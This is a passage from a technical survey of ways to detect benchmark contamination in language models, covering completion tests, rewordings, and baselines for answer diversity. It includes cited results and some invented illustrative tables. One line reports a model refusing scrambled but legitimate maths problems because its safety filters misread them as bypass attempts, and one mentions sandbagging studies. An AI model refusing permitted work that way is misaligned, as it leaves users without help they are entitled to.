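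A model's failure to complete a question is poor evidence that it never saw the question. Wu and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while the version trained further as an assistant completed only 7.4%. The later training evidently made the model less likely to continue the text but couldn't undo the earlier exposure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) searches the outputs of four recent base models for examples from 20 benchmarks, and likewise warns that finding no matches doesn't establish that the training data was clean.

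A positive result from a completion test is easier to interpret than one from CDD, since sampled answers may agree only because the question is easy. A completion test compares the output with text that the model would rarely reproduce by chance if enough of the question is missing. But the test depends on exact wording, so a model trained on a paraphrased or translated copy of a problem might be able to solve the problem and still fail to continue the original text.

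## Tests that reword or alter the question

Instead of keeping a question's original wording, as completion tests do, evaluators can change the question and check whether the model's answers change too.

Low variability is a warning sign of memorization when an evaluator resamples the original question. When the evaluator rewords the question, high variability is the warning sign instead, because the new wording may not trigger a memorized answer.

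### Four ways to change a question

Suppose the pen question appears on a multiple-choice test: "If 3 pens cost 2 dollars, what do 12 pens cost?" The options are 6, 8, 18 and 24 dollars, so the correct answer is B, 8 dollars.

A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the facts, as in "Pens are 3 for 2 dollars. How much is a dozen?" If accuracy falls, the model may have relied on the original wording.

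An indirect reference replaces something in the question with a description of it. For example, the question "At 3 pens for 2 dollars, what would it cost to buy one for each month of the year?" describes the number 12 instead of stating it. A drop in accuracy could mean that the original wording had triggered a memory, but the model also has the extra step of working out the number.

Changing the numbers creates a new problem, such as "If 3 pens cost 4 dollars, what do 15 pens cost?" The answer is now 20 dollars, so a model that recites "8 dollars" would be wrong. The new arithmetic may also be harder. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new versions of math problems that keep the original final answer, so evaluators don't have to work out new ones. However, a model that had stored only the final answer would still get those versions right.

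Reordering the options leaves the question unchanged but moves the answer "8 dollars" from B to D. This detects a model that memorized the letter, but not one that memorized the words. It also affects a model that favors B, so studies of sandbagging reorder options too.

### One question under both tests

The table shows invented results for three models, given as the number of correct answers out of 50 for each version of the question. The first model has memorized the exact question and its answer key. The second has trained on many rewordings of the question, all with the same numbers. The third has seen neither the question nor its rewordings but can usually do the arithmetic.

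| Version | Correct option | Memorized exact question | Trained on rewordings | Does the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B | 50 | 49 | 46 |
| Paraphrase | B | 21 | 48 | 45 |
| Indirect reference | B | 15 | 45 | 41 |
| Options reordered | D | 3 | 48 | 46 |
| New numbers | C | 13 | 14 | 45 |

An evaluator who only resampled the original question would find that all three models answer consistently. Two randomly chosen answers agree 100% of the time for the first model and 96% for the second. For the third, they agree 85% of the time if its four mistakes are all the same. Resampling alone could not distinguish a slightly better solver from the model that memorized the question.

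The models respond differently to the paraphrase. The first model now gets only 21 of its 50 answers right. If the other 29 split 12, 10 and 7 among the wrong options, two answers picked at random agree only 28% of the time. Its answers then vary more across samples as well as across wordings.

Reordering the options is even more revealing. The first model keeps choosing B, which is now wrong, and gets only three answers right, far fewer than the 12 or 13 expected from guessing. A harder question could lower a model's accuracy to the guessing rate but wouldn't normally lower it so far below that.

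The third model has memorized nothing but still loses five correct answers on the indirect reference. The first model's loss of 35 therefore overstates the effect of memorization, and subtracting those five gives a better estimate of 30. The second model passes every test except the one with new numbers.

### An audit of six models on MMLU

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied two of these changes to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They drew 100 questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write a paraphrase and an indirect reference for each one. Six models then answered all three versions at temperature zero:

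| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The average score fell by 5.1 points on paraphrases and 7.0 on indirect references, which Reddy M and Karmakar interpret as reliance on familiar wording. GPT-4o's score rose by 8.9 points on paraphrases, but it wrote them itself, so the phrasing may have suited it.

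But the rise may not be real. Reddy M and Karmakar also break the results down by subject, and there the average accuracy on the original questions is 66.0% instead of 61.5%, while the average for indirect references is still 54.5%. If the subject figures and the other four models' scores are right, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together averaged 69% on the originals, not 56%. GPT-4o could then have improved on paraphrases only if GPT-4o-mini had beaten it on the originals. Average accuracy would also have dropped more, by 9.6 points on paraphrases and 11.5 on indirect references.

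DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its score had almost no room to fall. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that the model had stored the ideas in MMLU without the exact words, but a fault in the test seems more likely. In a separate experiment, they blanked out one word in each of 513 questions. The other five models restored the exact word in 50% to 62% of cases, while R1 never did. R1 is a reasoning model, so a program that graded its reasoning instead of its final answer could have produced both results.

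Each subject's result comes from only about 17 questions. Law and ethics had the largest drops on indirect references, at 19.8 points. If GPT-4o had accidentally spoiled three of a subject's questions while rewriting them, and all six models had answered the originals correctly, accuracy would have fallen by about 18 points. Reddy M and Karmakar describe no separate check of the rewritten questions.

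They argue that the drops match the subjects' contamination rates, which they estimated by searching the web for 513 other MMLU questions. They flagged 13.8% of these because the search results contained the correct answer and enough of the question's text. But the match is loose, because the ethics questions came from Moral Scenarios, while the high contamination rates they cite are for Philosophy and Moral Disputes, based on nine questions each. The humanities as a whole had the lowest rate of the four subject categories.

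The audit also estimates, but does not measure, how much contamination raised scores. Reddy M and Karmakar multiplied accuracy by the contamination rate and by an assumed factor of 0.4. For science and math subjects, that gives 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4, or 5.4 points. A factor of 0.1 would have given 1.3 points from the same data.

Finally, they report signs of memorization on 72.5% of questions, because models could restore either a missing word or much of a hidden wrong option. They assume that a model would almost never restore the word without having seen the question, but models can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses newly generated questions as a control. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 guessed hidden options much less often on those questions than on existing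 benchmarks. This is better evidence of memorization, although the models guessed some options correctly even on the new questions.

### Ordinary sensitivity to phrasing

Models can change their answers after a rewording even when memorization isn't the cause. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with 13 models and four public benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any that were too close to the original wording, then used two automated checks to remove those that changed the meaning. All models answered with greedy decoding, so random sampling had little effect on the answers.

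Average accuracy across wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. These averages hide most of the variability in results on individual questions. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose by 3.8 points when its most common result across wordings replaced its result on the original. But the result changed on 22% of questions, so about 13% went from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong.

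Ordinary sensitivity to wording might therefore produce a drop of about 5.1 points, the paraphrase drop the audit reported, though a drop of 9.6 points would be harder to explain this way. Both comparisons are uncertain because the four benchmarks are public and the 13 models may have trained on some of the questions. Part of what looks like ordinary sensitivity could be the result of rewording that kept the models from recalling memorized answers.

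Faulty paraphrases can also lower scores. People who checked about 1,250 of Faghih and colleagues' question pairs agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, had exactly the same meaning. If 5% of the paraphrases had a different correct answer, a perfect model would score 5 percentage points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals.

On GSM8K, all 13 models lost 3.3 to 6.4 points on average across wordings, but most lost much less when the researchers took the majority result for each question. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on average, but its majority result was 93.6%. A few faulty or confusing paraphrases per question could produce this pattern. If the models had lost a memorized answer with every change of wording, the majority result should have fallen more.

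### When a new wording is harder or easier

Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, used simple addition to isolate the effect of difficulty, with seven wordings and 1,000 pairs of numbers. Before any extra training, Llama 2 7B did best with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values", although the two wordings mean the same thing. The length of the numbers affected its performance even more than the wording did.

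They then trained the model on 700 of the pairs, each in one wording, and tested it on all seven. For some number lengths, the model did better on unseen pairs in an easy wording than on leaked pairs in a hard one. An evaluator who compared those two results would have missed the leak. An easier rewording can offset the drop in accuracy that would reveal memorization, and a harder one can make a clean model look contaminated.

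Researchers can directly measure how rewording affects a test's difficulty by planting only some of the original questions in a model's training data. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) plants 660 questions from the GSM8K test and leaves out the other 659. It also rewords the whole test while keeping the numbers and answers. Suppose that rewording lowers accuracy by 12 points on the planted questions and 4 points on the others. The new wordings would then account for about 4 points of the 12-point drop, and the leak for the remaining 8.

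### Using other models as the control

For a released model, nobody outside the developer knows which questions leaked, so an evaluator has to estimate difficulty in another way. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use other models. The method has four steps:

1. Test a group of reference models on the original benchmark and on a comparison benchmark, such as a reworded version.
2. Fit a curve that links scores on the two benchmarks by rank. For example, the median score on one corresponds to the median score on the other.
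3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's original score from its score on the comparison benchmark.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual original score, and repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to estimate the uncertainty.

If S is the suspect model's score and H is the fitted curve, then

inflation = S(original) − H(S(comparison))

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark and 72% on the original, a gap of 12 points. But reference models that score 60% on the comparison benchmark would be expected to score only 37% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

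Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as inflated performance, whatever its cause, rather than as the presence of test questions in the training data. They look for three kinds by comparing a model's performance on a benchmark with its performance on a reworded version of the same test, a set of new questions in the same style, or a different test of the same skill. The last comparison is the hardest to interpret. Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its performance on a multiple-choice math test, but that test's format gave the model no room to write out its reasoning.

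The method was tested on 61 usable models, made by planting benchmark questions in the training data of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2. Comparing the benchmark questions with reworded versions detected 89% of the 46 models trained on the exact questions. Comparing them with new questions detected 98% of all 61 models, which include those trained on paraphrases.

They also applied it to 20 well-known models, testing each against the others. Reworded questions revealed no significant inflation in any of them, but new questions revealed four cases. Mistral 7B, for example, scored about 8 points too high on GSM8K. Any memorization in those models evidently wasn't tied to the exact wording.

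This comparison corrects for faulty or difficult rewordings as long as they affect all models similarly. It can't correct for a model that is unusually sensitive to phrasing. If most of the reference models trained on the same test, their inflated scores become part of the baseline, and the result doesn't show the inflation.

### Changing the numbers in GSM8K

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They ran 25 models on these versions. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this surprising because the reasoning steps were the same in every version.

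Chance can account for a spread of this size. Gemma averaged 79.1%, and its 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If it had an independent 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation would be 4.1 points. With a standard deviation of 3.0, the best and worst of 50 scores would typically be about 13 points apart.

The drop in accuracy from the original questions is more relevant to memorization. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added statements that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis, and "five of them were a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted those five from the total.

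| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation and argue more broadly that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data. Adding irrelevant statements is a weak test for contamination, because they can also mislead a model that has never seen the original problem.

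With only 100 original questions, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about 6.6 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues' main statistical test treats the original score as exact. They acknowledge that their results wouldn't be significant under a different test, recommended by other researchers, that allows for uncertainty in both scores.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between questions. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions of the questions contained larger numbers than the originals. When the researchers controlled for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

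Długosz and colleagues also varied the worked examples that precede each question in the prompt. When the examples led Phi-2 to write a short program to do the arithmetic, the gap between original and new questions disappeared. This suggests that Phi-2 had trouble with calculation rather than with unfamiliar problems. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. So GSM-Symbolic may have exposed memorization in a few models, but it doesn't support that conclusion for all 25.

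### Results on newer models

According to Faghih and colleagues, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reported in 2025 that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered scores but largely preserved the ranking of models. Scores would follow this pattern if the new wordings were harder. If only a few models had memorized the test, the ranking should have changed more.

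*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reuses the 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on. GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the problems included distracting context, but the performance of the newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. The prompts differed from those in earlier studies, so the results aren't directly comparable.

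Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tried much stranger changes on AIME problems. They reversed the order of words, wrote the text in zigzags or mixed two problems together, and in most cases told the model how to recover the original. They averaged the loss of accuracy over 13 such changes:

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
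| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron 7B | 53% |

Claude's score dropped mainly because of refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its rules. The smaller open models did fairly well when only words were substituted, but several scored zero when they had to reconstruct a problem letter by letter. Their scores therefore dropped more because they had trouble reading the text than because they relied on memorized answers.

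The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini don't rule out memorization either. The instructions told models to reconstruct the original problem before solving it, so a model that had memorized the problem could restore the familiar wording and then recite the answer.

These results make it hard to argue that the leading models of early 2026 depend heavily on a problem's exact presentation. They are much weaker evidence about whether those models trained on the test. A model that can solve nearly every problem without help will score about the same whether or not it has seen them, so altering the questions will barely change its score. GPT-4o was already this capable on GSM8K in 2024.

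### Models that trained on reworded questions

A model can also pass a rewording test because its training data contained other wordings of the question. Developers often search training data for test questions by looking for matching sequences of words. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier research showing that paraphrased questions escape such searches and still inflate scores. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that discussions of a question, fragments of its solution and text written by other models can remain after a developer removes the original.

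When Dekoninck and colleagues planted leaks of GSM8K in models' training data, a rewording test failed to detect exactly those models that had trained on paraphrases or had gone through the leaked data only once. Both are more likely in practice than repeated training on exact copies. For the models the test did detect, estimated score inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when the comparison used new questions instead of reworded ones. This means that more than half of the inflation typically remained on the reworded questions.

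Training on a single wording can also carry over to others. In another experiment, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues trained Llama 2 on addition problems and tested it on three wordings it hadn't seen. It averaged 71.0% after training four times on one wording and 61.4% after training once on each of four wordings. Repeating one wording may have helped more because it focused training on the addition. Some of the gain may have come from learning to add rather than from remembering the sums.

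The second model in the pen example passes the paraphrase, indirect-reference and reordering tests for this reason. It fails when the numbers change because it remembers "8 dollars" and can't do the calculation. But if its training data had also included versions with other numbers, like some of the variants that Liang and colleagues planted, it might have learned the method and passed that test too. The evaluator would then need problems that require a different method, and the model might score low on those only because they were harder.

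## How little uncontaminated models vary

An unchanging answer suggests memorization or rehearsal only if an uncontaminated model would have varied it. Finding out requires sampling answers and counting how often they repeat. Most measurements come from public tests and released models, so some of the questions may have leaked into training data. Even so, the measurements show that models repeat themselves for many reasons besides memorization, and that some models do so far more than others.

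### Ten answers with one meaning

Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, at a temperature of 1 and with a limit of 40 tokens per answer. The single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which all ten answers counted as having the same meaning, was 40%.

How much answers vary depends on the question. Ten answers about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds all said that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. Answers about what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride were split between the popular misquotation, "The British are coming!", and the historical "The Regulars are coming out".

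Much of the uniformity seems to come from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Liu compared the two versions of Qwen3-14B on the first 200 questions, along with several other tuned models:

| Model | Questions with one cluster | Average clusters in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
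| Zephyr 7B, tuned | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Tülu 3 8B, tuned | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The tuned Qwen model's ten answers all had the same meaning on 57 of the 200 questions, while Tülu 3's did on only one question. An evaluator who used Tülu 3 as the baseline for testing Qwen could easily mistake the effects of ordinary tuning for contamination.

Qwen's later training might have included TruthfulQA questions, so contamination could explain some of the difference. The Olmo 3 models allow a better check because their training data is public. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, searched the data from Olmo's later training stages for overlaps with 15 tests. For TruthfulQA, the overlap was 2% at most. Yet the version of Olmo that reasons before answering lost 79% of the base model's diversity on that test, measured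 by how much the meanings of 16 sampled answers differed. Six other tests, including HumanEval, had overlaps of 7% to 30% and showed the same pattern as the clean tests. A model's answers can therefore become much less varied even on a test that barely overlaps with its later training data.

### How the grouping rule changes the result

Liu's 40% single-cluster rate comes from the character-pair rule described earlier. Liu also grouped answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With a cut-off of 0.85, the single-cluster rate rose to 79%.

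On 322 of the 790 questions, the character-pair rule found several clusters where embeddings found only one. Liu takes the answers to these questions to vary in wording but not in meaning.

The character-pair rule gave the tuned Qwen model a rate of 28.5% on 200 questions. On the same questions, Farquhar and colleagues' entailment test, which checks whether two answers imply each other, gave 6% to 9%, depending on which model judged the pairs.

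The gap is even wider for Mistral 7B. Its rate was 1% by character pairs on 200 questions, but 78% by embeddings on 50 questions. A second embedding model gave 92%. With the first embedding model, raising the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.90 lowered the rate from 78% to 14%. The two embedding models' cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The two high totals are therefore little help to an evaluator who has to decide which questions to flag, although Liu treats them as confirming each other.

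None of these rules is clearly right. Entailment is strict, since one extra detail in an answer breaks the implication in one direction. Embeddings are lenient and may merge answers that share a topic but make different claims. Liu used entailment to check 30 questions whose answers had each formed a single cluster under embeddings, and only 19% of the answer pairs implied each other. The true share of questions whose answers all have the same meaning probably lies between the rates the two methods give. Single-cluster rates from different rules aren't comparable, so a rate means little without the rule that produced it.

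### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Some repetition is unavoidable on factual questions, which have a limited number of sensible answers, but requests such as "Write a metaphor about time" allow far more variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users and drew 50 answers to each from 25 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

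That comparison makes 0.8 look extraordinary because two random answers usually concern different subjects. In a September 2026 re-evaluation, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues propose a stricter baseline. They compare answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. Using the original answers from 43 of the models, they found a median similarity of 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did.

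Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So models repeat themselves two to three times as often as this baseline suggests, but a similarity of 0.8 between two answers doesn't show that they express the same idea. *Artificial Hivemind* now accepts part of the criticism and describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

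Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues plotted metaphors about time and saw two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When a language model labeled 2,150 of the original answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, and the remaining comparisons were many rarer ones. This corrects the description of the answers but hardly makes the models look more varied.

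Schaeffer and colleagues did replicate the similarity itself on 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. The variety of answers also depended on the prompt. When they asked for a metaphor in the role of a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

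Neither study has a human baseline. People asked for a metaphor about time might also usually mention a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Across all models, 95% of the trees were oaks and 95% of the tools were hammers. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

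These percentages pool many models, so they mostly show agreement between models. But Parikh also reports how much a single model's answers vary across samples. When asked eight times each to name a cheese and a fruit, Claude Fable 5 always answered "gouda" and "mango", although most models chose something else. On average, its eight answers to a request contained only 1.6 different words. "Name a cheese" has no answer key, so a stable and unusual answer can simply be a model's default.

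### Which stage of training is responsible

If one stage of training caused most of the narrowing, an evaluator could estimate a model's normal variability from how its developer trained it. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Next, they use preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Many then add reinforcement learning, which also lowers entropy, as described earlier.

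Liu attributes the lack of variation to preference tuning, mainly because of results from Zephyr 7B, whose intermediate versions are public. Across 200 questions, the single-cluster rate was 0% for the base model, 1.5% (three questions) after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% (eight questions) after preference tuning. The increase from three to eight could be chance, since a random split of eleven questions between the two versions would be at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

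Changes in the average number of clusters don't point specifically to preference tuning either. The average fell from 9.28 to 8.63 in the first stage and by almost the same amount, to 8.01, in the second. In Tülu 3, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 with supervised fine-tuning and then rose to 9.31 after the later stages. Liu's best evidence is the entropy of Zephyr's next-token probabilities, which fell by 0.12 in the first stage and 0.28 in the second.

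Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the narrowing starts earlier. They drew 50 answers to each of Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests after every stage of tuning and measured the average similarity:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
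| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that the answers have already converged after supervised fine-tuning. But the comparison includes no base models, so it can't show how much that stage added. The values for Tülu are also close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found between different ideas, using the same embedding model. Relative to that baseline, most of Tülu's excess similarity appeared during preference tuning, as Liu would predict, although Liu's own TruthfulQA results for Tülu showed the opposite. Most of Olmo's excess was already there after supervised fine-tuning.

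Fortier and colleagues go further and argue that the repetition is latent in base models and that tuning only brings it out. To test this, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five test topics. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic. For four of the five, one metaphor was clearly the most common.

Next they planted one metaphor per topic in the training data. When the metaphor used the comparison that was already most common, such as time as a river, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%. The model never repeated an odd comparison, such as time as a sandwich, after seeing one copy. It picked up the sandwich comparison only after five to seven copies.

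After a single exposure, a leaked answer may make a model's output more uniform if it matches what the model would have said anyway, but may have no visible effect if it conflicts with the model's habits. Evaluators would then see the most repetition where an uncontaminated model would also have repeated itself, which makes contamination harder to detect from repetition.

Base models with no fine-tuning also converged when the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help." With that opening, Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and Qwen3's compared it to a thief in 76%. Answers on other topics were less uniform. The most common comparison for nostalgia appeared in only 16% to 31% of answers. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it opened with three example metaphors, replacing familiar examples with less conventional ones cut the river's share from 82% to 27%.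 The study covered only one kind of task and five topics, so it shows that base models can converge, but not that tuning has no added effect on ordinary test questions.

The results from Olmo 3 may explain part of the disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues followed two lines of training that used the same three stages but different data. The Think line learned to reason from solutions by two teacher models, and the Instruct line learned from a wider range of sources. These are the changes in diversity as a share of the base model's, averaged over 15 tests:

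| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Narrow examples seem to remove most of the variety at once, leaving little for preference tuning to remove. Instruct began from Think's first tuned version, so the two lines aren't fully independent, and Instruct's later training may have restored some of the variety that version had lost. Still, the same stage had very different effects in the two lines. Parikh also found that supervised fine-tuning was the largest single step toward the common one-word answers in three open training pipelines.

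Liu's explanation therefore doesn't hold for every model, and neither does the view that tuning only reveals what was already there. A description of a model's training isn't enough to predict how much its answers should vary, so an evaluator has to sample the model to find out.

### Easy questions, short answers and sampling settings

Answer diversity depends as much on the question as on the model. Karouzos and colleagues found that diversity fell most on easy tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, the Think model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it was right 92% of the time, but 54% on a set of geometry problems, where it was right half the time. By the end of training, 16 answers to a GSM8K problem were equivalent to only 1.3 distinct answers.

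Part of this loss of diversity is unavoidable as models improve, because a model that makes fewer mistakes produces fewer different wrong answers. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike. On a set of simple programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the loss came from producing fewer wrong programs.

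Short answers also look more uniform, and multiple-choice tests are the extreme case. When Liu raised the length limit for Qwen3-14B from 40 to 200 tokens on 50 questions, the single-cluster rate fell from 32% to 8%. Some of the drop comes from the grouping rule, because long texts are less likely to meet the threshold for a match.

Temperature has a similar effect. On 50 questions with five samples each, Liu's single-cluster rate was 62% at a temperature of 0.3 and 38% at 1.5. The effect can be much larger on a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model chooses option B with 80% probability and option C with 20% at a temperature of 1. The chance that it chooses B in at least nine of ten samples is 38%. At a temperature of 0.3, B's probability rises to 99%, and that chance rises to 99.6%.

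With a commercial service, the evaluator may not control the temperature, because Parikh notes that providers don't all apply the requested setting. A service may also cache an answer and return the same text when it receives an identical prompt. Fifty requests would then give one sample and 49 copies, which would look like perfect memorization. Running an open model on one's own hardware avoids both problems.

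Refusals can also produce identical text, because a model may decline with the same sentence every time, whether or not it has seen the question before. Liu found few refusals on TruthfulQA but warns that they could raise the single-cluster rate of commercial models with strict safety filters. Refusals are easy to recognize, so an evaluator can count them separately first.

### Stable answers and correct answers

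A stable wrong answer would be a useful warning sign of contamination if clean models were stable only on questions they knew. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) show how often models give such answers. They asked several open models each question from MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, ten times, and counted a question as stable if the model chose the same option at least nine times.

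| Model | Temperature | Stable questions | Stable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, tuned | 0.3 | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, tuned | 1.0 | 87% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.3 | 79% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 1.0 | 50% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.3 | 53% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.0 | 11% | 94% |
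| Granite 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.3 | 78% | 73% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, tuned | 1.0 | 44% | 84% |

Llama 3.3 70B gave stable answers to nearly every question at a temperature of 0.3, and those stable answers were wrong on 18% of the test. Its overall accuracy was 80.5%, so knowing that an answer was stable barely helped predict whether it was correct. For the smaller models, stability predicted correctness better at higher temperatures, where fewer answers were stable. At a temperature of 1, the base version of Llama 3 8B answered 43% of all questions correctly, but 94% of the few it answered stably.

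On MedQA, a medical exam with five options per question, stability was a poorer guide to correctness. BioMistral 7B, a small model fine-tuned for medicine, was stable on 75% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 but right on only a third of those.

Pinhanez and colleagues didn't control for contamination and warn that it may have inflated stability, especially in the larger models. The Granite results offer a partial control because IBM took special care to keep benchmarks out of its Granite models' training data. Granite 3.1 8B was still stable on 78% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, almost exactly the same share as the tuned Llama 3 8B. Some benchmark questions may still have leaked, but contamination is unlikely to explain stability on more than three quarters of a test. A detector that flagged every stable question as contaminated would therefore be useless under these conditions.

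### How many flags would be correct

These baselines determine how far an evaluator can trust a flag. Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 questions are contaminated, and a detector flags every question whose ten sampled answers form one cluster. Suppose it flags 90 of the 100 contaminated questions.

If the model also gives uniform answers to 28.5% of the 900 clean questions, as the tuned Qwen3-14B did on TruthfulQA, the detector wrongly flags about 257. Only 90 of 347 flags are then correct, or 26%. If the model does so on 1% of the clean questions, as Mistral 7B did, the detector wrongly flags nine, and 90 of 99 flags are correct, or 91%. The other measured rates give these results:

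| Rate used for clean questions | Source of the rate | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Tülu 3 8B, character pairs | 4.5 | 95% |
| 1% | Mistral 7B, character pairs | 9 | 91% |
| 5.5% | Llama 3.2 3B, character pairs | 49.5 | 65% |
| 6% | Qwen3-14B, entailment | 54 | 63% |
| 28.5% | Qwen3-14B, character pairs | 256.5 | 26% |
| 79% | All 790 questions, embeddings | 711 | 11% |

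The two Qwen rows use the same answers to the same 200 questions. Changing only the grouping rule raises the share of correct flags from 26% to 63%.

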